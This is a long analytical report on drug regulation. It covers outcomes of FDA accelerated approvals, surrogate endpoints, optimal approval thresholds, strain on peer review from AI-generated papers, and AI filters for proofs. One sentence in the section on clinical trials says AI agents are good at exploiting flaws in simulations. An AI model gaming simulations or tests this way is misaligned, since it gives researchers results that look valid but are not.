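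Nobody can know which row applies to a new AI system without testing some of its candidates properly. A regulator could therefore spend its 100 yearly trials on a random sample of releases instead of testing them in order of arrival. If the true share of sound releases were 31%, the regulator could estimate it to within about nine percentage points, then decide whether the untested releases should stay in use.

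It could also add another early test. If the new test had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, 64 good and 36 bad candidates per 1,000 would pass both. Then 64% of releases would be good, and the queue for 10,000 candidates would fall to ten years, but the second test would also reject 16 more good candidates per 1,000. Independent errors are hard to achieve, because two tests built on the same data or the same theory of a disease tend to be wrong about the same candidates.

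### Setting the bar by disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applied similar reasoning to the final trial. Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. They looked for the threshold and trial size that would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones.

They measured harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, an estimate based on US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting an effective drug at the severity of the disease, which combines its deaths with the disability of people living with it. They also counted harm during the trial, since a larger trial exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays one that may work.

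| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

On these figures, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a version of the analysis in the *Journal of Econometrics* under the same title.

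The result depends heavily on the share of drugs assumed to work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all drugs entering the final trial do. If 60% work, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than fail. Putting 30% into their equations lowers the threshold to about 11%, and 10% lowers it to about 4%, close to the usual standard. So a deadly disease justifies much weaker proof only if a decent share of the candidates work.

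Their model also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect which drugs companies submit. If a company knows its drug is useless but the drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, a trial is worth paying for only if approval would be worth more than 40 times the trial's cost. At a 27.9% chance, approval would have to be worth only about 3.6 times the cost. A lenient threshold therefore attracts worse candidates, which lowers the base rate of effective drugs that justified the leniency.

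UCLA researchers have devised another model that adjusts the acceptable risk of approving an ineffective drug to the needs of its patients, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier information. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* describes the guidance as a landmark that comprehensively covers how to specify that earlier information. A company that uses these methods has to state its starting assumptions, so others can dispute them.

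### How shorter trials change what companies develop

The length of testing also affects which candidates exist. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before human trials begin. Each extra year of trials therefore leaves the company with one less year of protected sales.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines the effect in cancer, where trials that count deaths take longer when patients live longer. It describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

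The pattern held across trials registered from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, a group with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, while about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, whose rate is about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Publicly funded trials were also rarer for groups of patients with longer survival, but the drop was steeper for privately funded trials.

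Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted blood counts and related measures in place of survival. These blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among them, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were easier to study, they should have had more trials in this group too.

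The researchers estimated from this comparison that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long trials kept companies from developing some treatments. The release rule leaves out the benefit of developing such treatments because it covers only candidates that already exist.

But the gain depends on a good surrogate. The paper's theory assumes a surrogate that predicts survival perfectly, and the researchers warn that an invalid one could attract investment without extending anyone's life. Doctors widely trust the measures used in blood cancers, but tumour shrinkage predicts survival much less well in most solid tumours. Extra investment there could go to drugs that shrink tumours and do little else. The blood cancer evidence is a strong argument for finding better surrogates, but it gives less support to accepting doubtful ones.

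### When cheap production removes a filter

The work needed to produce a candidate used to be another defence against weak ones in research. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that scientific publishing relied on this, because a plausible paper took enough expertise and time to discourage people with nothing to report. AI has made papers easier to produce, but it has not made them easier to check to a comparable degree. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because paper mills can go on using unreliable systems as long as journals reward papers that merely look sound.

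In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) works through the consequences in a mathematical model of peer review. Researchers know how good their work is, but the journal's editor sees only each paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor decides how closely reviewers should examine papers of each scope.

An hour of review achieves more when it goes to strong research, so the editor would like to give ambitious papers from strong researchers more attention. But then weak researchers will want to write ambitious papers too. They refrain only as long as

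gain from being reviewed as a strong researcher ≤ extra cost of writing the bigger paper

Few weak researchers will write the bigger paper if it takes an extra year, but many will if AI cuts the year to a week. The editor can demand even bigger papers, but reviewers must then read them. Achim proves that preserving a fixed gain on the left-hand side would eventually take more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The editor's best response is to narrow the difference in treatment, which gives strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more.

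Once production is easy enough, making it easier never increases the knowledge that a given number of review hours can establish, and it may reduce it. This is true even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they expect their time to achieve something, so they offer less time when it achieves less. Easier production would not do this damage if the editor could see quality directly.

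The model doesn't estimate how far production costs must fall before this happens, or how large the loss would be. It also assumes that AI doesn't change the cost of reviewing. Better checking tools and better information at the first screening would help. In a version with two types of researcher, a submission fee that depends on scope can fully restore the ideal allocation once production costs are low enough.

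Achim cites some signs of strain. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In a major submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but 22% in 2024. AI cannot explain all of that decline, which began well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Drug development still has a filter of this kind, because companies pay for their own trials and seldom spend tens of millions on a molecule they don't believe in. Accelerated approval weakens the filter somewhat by letting a company earn money after a smaller trial, and releasing candidates based on a computed score would remove it almost entirely.

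### Sparing the experts

When reviewers are scarce, software can help them get through more good work by discarding bad work first. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter that does this for mathematical proofs. In their approach, called *one-sided verification*, they limit the share of valid proofs the filter may wrongly reject, to 5% for example, and try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible within that limit. This reflects a judgement that losing a rare discovery is worse than reading another bad proof.

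Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, R the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and F the share of valid proofs that it rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, experts have to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

proofs. In the earlier example, where p was 10%, R was 80% and F was 20%, this comes to 3.25, which matches the 260 releases for 80 good candidates.

A common way to build such a filter is to ask an AI model for many verdicts on a proof and count the votes. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes soon stopped helping. Their system, OSVerify, has two parts. One searches for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller pieces. The other decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. A model that struggles to find an error may still recognise it when it is pointed out.

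With the limit at 5%, voting rejected 38% of invalid proofs on a set of competition problems, and OSVerify rejected 70%. Training the part of OSVerify that judges errors raised its rate to 90%. If one proof in 100 were valid, experts would read about 65 proofs to find each valid one with voting, 32 with OSVerify and 12 with the trained version. The improvement was smaller on research-level problems, where voting rejected 36% of invalid proofs, OSVerify 58% and the trained version 62%. On average, OSVerify left experts 46% fewer invalid proofs to read than voting did, and the trained version left 57% fewer.

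The researchers chose their cut-offs using proofs they already knew to be valid or invalid. On new problems, someone would have to estimate the cut-off from a sample, and the filter might discard more than 5% of the valid proofs. Outside the benchmarks, however, the researchers report that the filter found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it and helped to resolve three open conjectures.

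An expert reads every proof that passes this filter, so a wrong pass only wastes the expert's time. When a drug wrongly passes an early test and goes on sale, patients take it. So a filter may be good enough to choose which candidates to test first but far too weak to choose which to release. Proofs also suit this method unusually well because their errors are in the text, whereas a description of a molecule may contain no sign that it will damage the heart.

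### Fast checks and slow checks

Some mathematical results now need almost no expert time to verify. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes proof assistants such as Lean as the clearest case of reliable automatic checking, because a program, not an AI model's opinion, determines whether each step follows. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) gives the example of some 17 million lines of Lean code released as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Independent researchers reported that the code compiled within hours, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions. The same researchers expect that understanding the proof may take years.

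When Tc is only a few hours, early release gains almost nothing. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement and its definitions capture the problem they meant to solve, but they don't have to recheck every step. Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language take much longer to check. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, mathematicians were still examining a 166-page result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts appeared.

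In software security, a queue can also form after a discovery has been checked. A working attack can prove within minutes that a flaw is real, but the program's maintainers must then write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. If AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can do this, the backlog grows no matter how quickly each flaw is confirmed. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a drug is still on sale after its confirmatory trial has failed.

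Checking is sometimes slow only because producers leave out what others need to do it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run available, though publishing these would take little effort.

Medicine has no such easy remedy. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up research more in fields where computers can check the results than in fields that need physical tests. Clinical trials need volunteers, and many trials already finish late or stop early because they cannot recruit enough people. Existing patient records can help researchers choose what to test, but they mostly show correlations under past treatments, not the effects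 of a new one. Simulations can also help screen candidates, though AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws.

AI could make recruitment harder by producing treatments for narrower groups of patients. Suppose 50,000 people have a disease and 5% of them would join a trial. Those 2,500 volunteers could fill five trials of 500 people. If researchers divide the disease into ten equally common subtypes, each with its own treatment, only 250 volunteers are available for each treatment, too few for a trial of 500.

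The cost of testing can rise or fall a great deal over time. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. If the cost of confirmatory trials also doubled every nine years and the budget stayed fixed, a system that could run 100 trials a year now would manage 50 a year in nine years and 25 a year nine years after that. It would never complete more than about 1,300 trials, so half of the 2,600 candidates in the example would never get one.

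## What became of the drugs approved early

The main count of what happened to cancer drugs after accelerated approval is *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). It used FDA records to find every cancer indication that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022, a total of 166 indications for 113 drugs, and checked the status of each at the end of August 2024. The FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still open. The median time was 3.10 years to conversion and 3.82 years to withdrawal, and a quarter of withdrawals took more than 7.9 years.

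Among the 102 conversions, 34 confirmatory trials showed a gain in overall survival. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

The FDA has verified a benefit for three in five of these indications, and makers have shown longer survival for one in five, or 34 of 166. Supporters of the pathway can therefore cite the first figure and critics the second. To choose between them, one has to know how the open cases are likely to end and what the FDA accepted as proof.

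### The open cases

If the FDA eventually converts all 34 open indications, the conversion rate will be 82%. If all of them fail, the withdrawal rate will be 39%. The open cases will probably do somewhat worse than the settled ones, because good drugs tend to convert sooner. Tibau and colleagues found that indications with a survival gain converted in a median of 2.15 years, against 3.70 years for the rest. They suggest that patients and doctors treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign. But some of the 34 had been on the market for less than three years, which is too short for the lack of a conversion to be a bad sign.

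Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* avoids this problem by looking only at older approvals. It covers 46 cancer indications approved from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so at least nine of the converted indications gained regular approval without evidence of either.

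### Whether verdicts are coming faster

*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer indications from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2, and the median time to conversion to full approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3. Liu's team also found that withdrawals had become faster, but in their data the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6 over 2013–2017.

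Studies like these can understate how long recent approvals take to convert. Suppose that half of the indications approved each year take two years to convert and the other half take six. Four years after approval, only the faster half has converted, so the average conversion time appears to be two years instead of four. The 3.10-year median has the same problem, since an indication approved at the end of 2022 could count towards it only if the FDA converted it within 20 months. The rise that Liu's team found is less open to this objection, though it rests on a few dozen indications. The evidence that failed drugs are now withdrawn sooner is therefore better than the evidence that successful ones are confirmed sooner.

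Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. The median time to conversion to regular approval was 2.78 years when the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. FDA officials quoted by The Cancer Letter (2022) reported a similar gap for conversions, 3.0 years compared with 5.0, and a larger one for withdrawals, 3.8 years compared with 7.3.

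Part of the gap exists simply because the trials started earlier. A five-year trial that starts two years before approval ends three years after it, even if it runs no faster. The earlier finish still matters to patients, who spend less time taking an unverified drug. But companies may also start early when they believe in a drug, so requiring every company to start early might not reproduce the whole gap.

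Indications with a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety notice, also took longer to convert to full approval, a median of 4.61 years, compared with 2.90 for the others.

### Which approvals ended in withdrawal

In a companion study, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) examined whether anyone could have predicted the failures. Their count differs by one, with 31 withdrawals among 133 settled indications. They graded the trial behind each accelerated approval on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that accounts for survival, side effects and quality of life and can also grade single-arm trials.

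Two-thirds of the trials (86 of 130) earned a low grade. Indications supported by these trials had 4.63 times the odds of withdrawal of the others, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.50 to 14.33. At that ratio, if makers withdrew one in ten of the better-graded indications, they would withdraw about one in three of the low-graded ones. Drugs aimed at a specific genetic feature of the tumour had about a quarter of the odds of withdrawal that other drugs had, as did drugs that the FDA had designated breakthrough therapies.

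So the early evidence did help predict what happened later, and the FDA's breakthrough designations somewhat predicted it too. This is partly circular, though, because the FDA decides both which drugs to call breakthroughs and which accelerated approvals to convert to regular ones.

The size of the early effect matters too. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a median response rate in single-arm trials of 38% for US drugs that later converted to full approval and 24% for those later withdrawn. The two groups overlap a great deal. One drug converted after shrinking tumours in 12% of patients, and another was withdrawn after doing so in 66%.

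Withdrawals have also become more common. Among settled indications, 6 of the 54 approved from 1992 to 2012 were withdrawn, compared with about a third of those approved from 2013 to 2022. Immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release a brake on the immune system, account for 8 of the 31 withdrawals. Used alone, they often failed to beat standard chemotherapy in randomised trials.

### Confirming one surrogate with another

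Suppose a drug wins accelerated approval because it shrank tumours in 35 of 100 patients. Its maker then runs a randomised trial of 600 patients and finds that the median time before tumours grow is seven months with the drug and five with chemotherapy, but that the two groups live equally long. The FDA can accept the two extra months of progression-free survival as verification of the drug's benefit and convert the approval to a regular one, which ends the maker's duty to test that benefit.

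This kind of confirmation adds randomised evidence that the drug delays tumour growth, which the first trial could not provide because it had no comparison group. It is still unknown whether the delay helps patients, and for most solid tumours progression-free survival is a weak or moderate guide to that.

Of the 48 conversions Liu's team examined, 19 were based on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival. Seven were based on response rate, usually together with how long the responses lasted. In the remaining case, the FDA converted the approval even though the confirmatory trial was negative.

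Using the same measure to approve a drug and later to confirm its benefit is harder to defend. Gyawali, a cancer researcher who has studied these trials, told RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, that it is "a contradiction". Measuring tumour shrinkage again gives a more precise figure but doesn't show whether patients benefit from the shrinkage. The exception is when researchers have since validated the surrogate measure, as they did with viral load in HIV.

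Some conversions involve no randomised comparison at any stage. Du and colleagues traced 69 US conversions of drugs first approved on single-arm trials. The confirming evidence came from a randomised trial in 54 cases, longer follow-up of the original single-arm trial in 11, and a new single-arm trial in 4. A recent conversion also appears to have relied on longer follow-up of the original trial. In October 2026, HMP Global Learning Network reported that the FDA had converted pembrolizumab's approval for tumours with many mutations on the results of KEYNOTE-158, the single-arm trial that had supported the accelerated approval.

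Companies are not necessarily dodging their obligations when they do this, since the FDA often asks for no more. Du and colleagues read the requirements attached to 161 accelerated approvals based on single-arm trials:

| Endpoint the FDA required in the confirmatory trial | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Overall survival | 39 (24%) |
| Progression-free survival | 45 (28%) |
| Response rate | 31 (19%) |
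| Other time-based surrogates | 4 (2%) |
| None specified | 42 (26%) |

In nearly half of these cases, then, the terms of approval named a surrogate as sufficient proof before the confirmatory trial reported.

Conversion to regular approval may involve different patients as well as a different measure. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different indication from the accelerated one. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 38% of conversions moved to an earlier line of treatment and 17% to a broader group of patients. A survival gain in an earlier line of treatment doesn't show whether the drug helps the people for whom the FDA first approved it.

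Cliff, one of the researchers, told AACR that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because getting further trials finished or removing the drug then becomes harder. The company has little reason to run a survival trial voluntarily, since a bad result could end the sales it already has and a good one would only add to them.

### The FDA's case

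FDA officials have judged much the same record favourably. Mezher (2018), in *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*, describes their review of 93 cancer indications approved up to May 2017. Makers had met their confirmatory requirements for 51, in a median of 3.4 years. Another 37 were unfinished, and 5 had been withdrawn. The officials concluded that the programme had brought promising drugs to seriously ill patients faster, and argued that overall survival and quality of life can be impractical as main endpoints.

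They have a point about survival, because *crossover*, the switch of comparison patients to the new drug, narrows the gap between the groups. Suppose a drug adds an average of six months of life no matter when a patient starts it, and 60% of the comparison group eventually take it. That raises the comparison group's average by 3.6 months, so the gap shrinks from 6 months to 2.4. Detecting the smaller gap takes about six times as many patients. A trial planned around the full six months would probably show no significant survival gain, even though the drug works.

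Crossover therefore accounts for some of the 68 conversions without a survival gain, though nobody has worked out how many. It is a weaker explanation when the drug is for patients who die quickly, since they have little time to switch treatments. It also doesn't explain the missing quality-of-life results, which researchers can collect before anyone switches. Cliff recommends insisting on survival as the measure in highly lethal cancers such as glioblastoma, a brain tumour, and collecting good quality-of-life data in slower ones, where later treatments make survival harder to compare.

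The best evidence for the FDA's view comes from outside the agency. On the European scale, 46 of the 98 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues could grade showed a high benefit and 23 a low one. Of 101 first trials of the same drugs, only 12 showed a high benefit and 62 a low one. Some of this improvement comes from better trials, because small single-arm trials have little chance of showing the survival gains that the scale rewards. Still, nearly half of the converted indications turned out to be substantial advances by this scale, and these converted fastest. Patients got them years earlier than they otherwise might have. They include pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma and trastuzumab deruxtecan for a common type of breast cancer, both of which doctors now regard as essential.

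### China, and diseases other than cancer

China has a similar pathway, called conditional approval. By August 2025, according to Du and colleagues, its regulator had approved 105 cancer indications this way on single-arm trials. Conversions took a median of 826 days in China and 1,069 in the United States, but the difference is a poor measure of which country checks its drugs better. Most of the Chinese approvals date from 2020 or later, so slow conversions have not had time to happen. Many of the drugs had also shown their benefit in trials elsewhere before their makers applied in China. Only two of the 69 Chinese approvals whose terms were public specified the endpoint that the confirmatory trial had to use.

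AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) describes a study of 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024. They included 12 vaccines, 11 drugs for neurological diseases and 10 for non-cancerous blood diseases.

| Group | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer indications, approved 1992–2022 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
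| US cancer indications, approved 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| US cancer indications with single-arm trials, to August 2025 | 161 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| Chinese cancer indications with single-arm trials, to August 2025 | 105 | 24% | 2% | 74% |
| US products for other diseases, approved 2013–2024 | 50 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

The differences in the last column come largely from how recent the approvals are. The 28 open products outside cancer had been on the market for a median of 3.70 years, while the median planned time to submit a confirmatory trial was 4.64 years, so many were not yet due. (Some trials in every group are overdue, which is a matter of enforcement.)

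Drugs outside cancer are confirmed on surrogate measures about as often as cancer drugs are. Of the 19 conversions, 10 relied on surrogate measures, and 7 products used the same endpoint for accelerated approval and for conversion. Repeating an endpoint is less objectionable when the measure is known to be good. An antibody level can be a reliable sign of protection for some vaccines, but a protein measured in the brain may be a poor guide to whether a patient with dementia can still live at home.

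### Skipping the promise to confirm

All of these figures leave out drugs that received regular approval based on a surrogate measure without going through accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in *JAMA* by Shkabari and colleagues, which examined 385 FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated approvals, and most of the rest were regular approvals of new uses for existing drugs. Surrogate measures supported most of the 385 approvals.

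| Share of cancer approvals based on | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival as the main endpoint | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival as the main endpoint | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate as the main endpoint | 10.0% | 42.6% |
| A single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |

In recent years, most approvals based on surrogates were regular approvals. These approvals carry neither the cautionary label nor the duty to run a further trial. Shkabari and colleagues describe this as losing the "safety net" of confirmatory trials.

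The shift is partly defensible. About two-thirds of the 2021–2025 approvals were based on phase 3 trials, and when a drug is approved for a new use, doctors already have experience with it. Progression-free survival from a large randomised trial is better evidence than tumour shrinkage in 100 patients. But the study left out blood cancers, where doctors have the most reason to trust early measures, so its findings concern tumours in which those measures are usually only weakly linked to survival.

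These regular approvals are a clearer example of giving up validation than most accelerated ones, if giving up validation means that no one is obliged to find out whether a drug helps. They also affect how to read the conversion figures. When a company with fairly strong surrogate evidence can go straight to regular approval, the more doubtful drugs are left in the accelerated pathway, and that pathway's record will look worse than that of surrogate-based approval as a whole.

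### Reading the withdrawal rate

In the FDA's 2018 review, only 5% of indications had been withdrawn, partly because 40% of the trials had not finished. Ten of the 46 indications approved from 2013 to 2017 were eventually withdrawn. Of the 31 withdrawals up to August 2024, 24 came in the last five years.

A low withdrawal rate can also result from lenient standards for confirming a drug's benefit. If the FDA requires only evidence of delayed tumour growth, a drug can pass without lengthening life. The FDA may also leave a drug on sale after its trial fails. Pazdur, who headed the agency's cancer centre, argued in an interview reported in Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval* that a failed trial calls for careful evaluation and should not lead automatically to withdrawal. That is reasonable, because a trial can fail through bad design or bad luck, but it means that the number of withdrawals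 depends on the agency's judgement as well as on the drugs.

By May 2026 the FDA had converted 124 accelerated cancer approvals to regular approval, up from 105 in August 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). Withdrawals almost stopped over the same period. The removal of Xpovio's lymphoma indication in April 2026 was the first in cancer since 2024. These figures could mean that the FDA is choosing better drugs or that it has become less willing to remove bad ones.

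A withdrawal doesn't mean the pathway failed. A programme in which half the drugs failed could still be worthwhile if the failed drugs did much less harm than the working drugs did good, and left the market within a few years. A programme with no failures would probably be rejecting drugs worth trying.

A drug can lose an approval and still be useful. Romidepsin lost an indication after its confirmatory trial failed, but it seems to help patients with one subtype of T-cell lymphoma, whom the trial did not specifically target. The myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin lost its accelerated approval as a single treatment because it did no better than existing drugs. The FDA approved it again in late 2025 as part of a combination that had beaten standard treatment, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*.

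Withdrawals count against the pathway only when nobody learned whether the drug worked. That was true of 9 of the 31 withdrawals, which Tibau and colleagues attribute to a lack of confirmatory data. They attribute another 12 to a lack of benefit and 10 to concerns about safety or efficacy.

### What slower approval would have done

None of these studies can show how the same patients would have fared if the FDA had waited. That would take a comparison group of similar drugs that the agency held back until their trials finished. No such group exists, so researchers have only rough substitutes for it.

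Evidence of longer survival is about as common among accelerated cancer approvals as among cancer approvals in general. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* covers 392 FDA cancer approvals from 2006 to 2023, by any route. For 32%, there was evidence of longer survival, either at approval or later. Another 28% had been tested for a survival gain without showing one, 33% had not yet been tested, and 7% had left the market. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, 27 of 90 accelerated indications from 2012 to 2020 (30%) had evidence of a survival gain, 30 had none and 33 were unknown. The larger group includes many accelerated approvals, which blurs the comparison, but there is little sign that ordinary approval of cancer drugs has produced much more evidence of longer survival.

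*Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* examined 52 uses of cancer drugs that had received FDA accelerated approval and later went before the European Medicines Agency and then NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for. Five had shown a survival gain by the time of the European decision, and four more had by the time of the English one. The other 43 still had no demonstrated survival gain.

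Delay in China had a similar result. China and the United States both granted early approval for 38 cancer indications based on single-arm trials, and China's approvals came an average of three years later. By August 2025, 26 of the 38 were still awaiting confirmation in China, compared with 22 in the United States.

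## Life years gained and money spent through early access

The simplest estimate of the benefit of approving a drug early multiplies the number of people who would take it by how much longer they would live because of it. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* did this for cancer drugs with a known survival gain. Erlotinib adds about two months of life in lung cancer, and 152,794 North Americans a year could take it, so approving it a year sooner could gain up to 25,975 years of life. Pertuzumab adds almost 16 months in one type of breast cancer, but only 9,106 people a year are eligible, so approving it a year sooner could gain at most 11,929 years.

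This calculation assumes that every eligible patient gets the drug and leaves out drugs that turn out not to work. A fuller model has to count the people who took each drug before its benefit was known, including those who gained nothing.

### From prescriptions to years of life

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci et al., 2025) presents such a model for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The FDA granted accelerated approval to 97 cancer indications from 2012 to 2020, and the researchers found Medicare spending data for 90 of them.

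For each indication, early access ran from accelerated approval until conversion, withdrawal or the end of 2020. The model includes only patients who started the drug in that period, since later patients would have got a converted drug anyway.

Medicare publishes how many people use each drug but not what they use it for. The team therefore used claims from a large private insurer's Medicare plans to estimate what share of each drug's users were new and had the relevant cancer. In 2013, for example, Medicare recorded 645 users of the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin. From the claims, the team estimated that 85% were new users and that half of those took it for the use that had accelerated approval, which leaves 274. Medicare's count covered only the 72% of its members in the government-run plan, so the team divided by 0.72 to get 381 patients.

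The next step was survival. Trials usually report a median, the time by which half the patients have died, but a count of life years needs the whole survival curve. The team assumed that the death rate stays constant over time, which makes the curve *exponential*. If the median is m months, the share of patients still alive after t months is

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

The area under this curve is the average time lived. If a drug raises median survival from 12 months to 18, patients eventually gain 8.7 months on average. This is more than the 6-month difference in medians because some patients live far beyond the median. But the model stops at the end of 2022, so for a patient who started treatment at the end of 2020, it counts only the 2.7 months gained in the first two years.

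The team calculated the added cost by subtracting Medicare's average yearly spending on the drugs in a trial's comparison group from its spending on the drugs in the treatment group. Patients in the model incurred these costs for as long as they stayed on treatment, which the team estimated from progression-free survival.

### What Medicare patients gained

An estimated 178,708 patients got early access and lived 76,164 more years as a result, at an added cost of $20.1 billion. That is about five months of life and $112,000 per patient, or $263,371 per life year. Analysts in the United States commonly treat $100,000 to $150,000 for a year of healthy life as reasonable value. The results varied enormously by cancer:

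| Cancer | Patients | Life years gained | Average gain per patient | Added cost per life year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | 19 months | $25,947 |
| Lung cancer | 30,501 | 22,286 | 9 months | $91,339 |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | 5 months | $383,747 |
| Breast cancer | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days | $4.5 million |

Melanoma and lung cancer accounted for three-quarters of the life years gained and about 15% of the money spent. The remaining quarter cost roughly $900,000 per life year. In lymphoma, Medicare spent an extra $2.8 billion, with an estimated small net loss of life years.

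Indications that were later withdrawn accounted for a fairly small share of the spending, at $2.9 billion, and about 17% of patients received drugs for them. If the FDA had approved only the indications it later converted to regular approval, the cost per life year would still have been $221,545. Medicare spent much more, $11.9 billion, on indications with no survival benefit, many of which the FDA converted on surrogate endpoints.

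Counting patients instead of drugs can make the pathway look better. Only 30% of the indications had evidence of longer survival, but 45.3% of patients took a drug for one of them. Patterson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, argue for counting patients because a tally of drugs gives a rarely used product the same weight as a popular one. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund, but the point is sound. Counting patients doesn't always favour the pathway. In 2020, 17,455 Medicare patients received drugs for indications without a survival benefit, compared with 9,517 for indications with one.

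Breast cancer is an example of this. Three of the six breast cancer indications extended survival, but their early access periods averaged 16.3 months, compared with 36.4 months for the other three. Most patients therefore took the drugs that did not extend life. Under the release rule, that imbalance raises the threshold for early release.

When Naci's team capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life year gained fell by about a third, to $178,728. Much of the poor value came from long waits to find out whether the drugs worked.

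### The industry-funded estimate

Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a much larger gain of 263,000 life years across 911,000 patients, from a 2024 paper by Benedict and colleagues. Johnson & Johnson, which sells drugs that came through the pathway, paid for the research and carried it out with Evidera, a consultancy, according to the company's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. Two members of the Kaltenboeck team work for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US body that assesses the value of drugs. The American Cancer Society and a Harvard fellowship supported the Medicare study.

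| | Medicare study | Johnson & Johnson study |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals included | 90 indications, 2012–2020 | 69 products, 2006–2021 |
| Patients | Medicare members | US patients of all ages |
| Number of patients | 178,708 | 911,000 |
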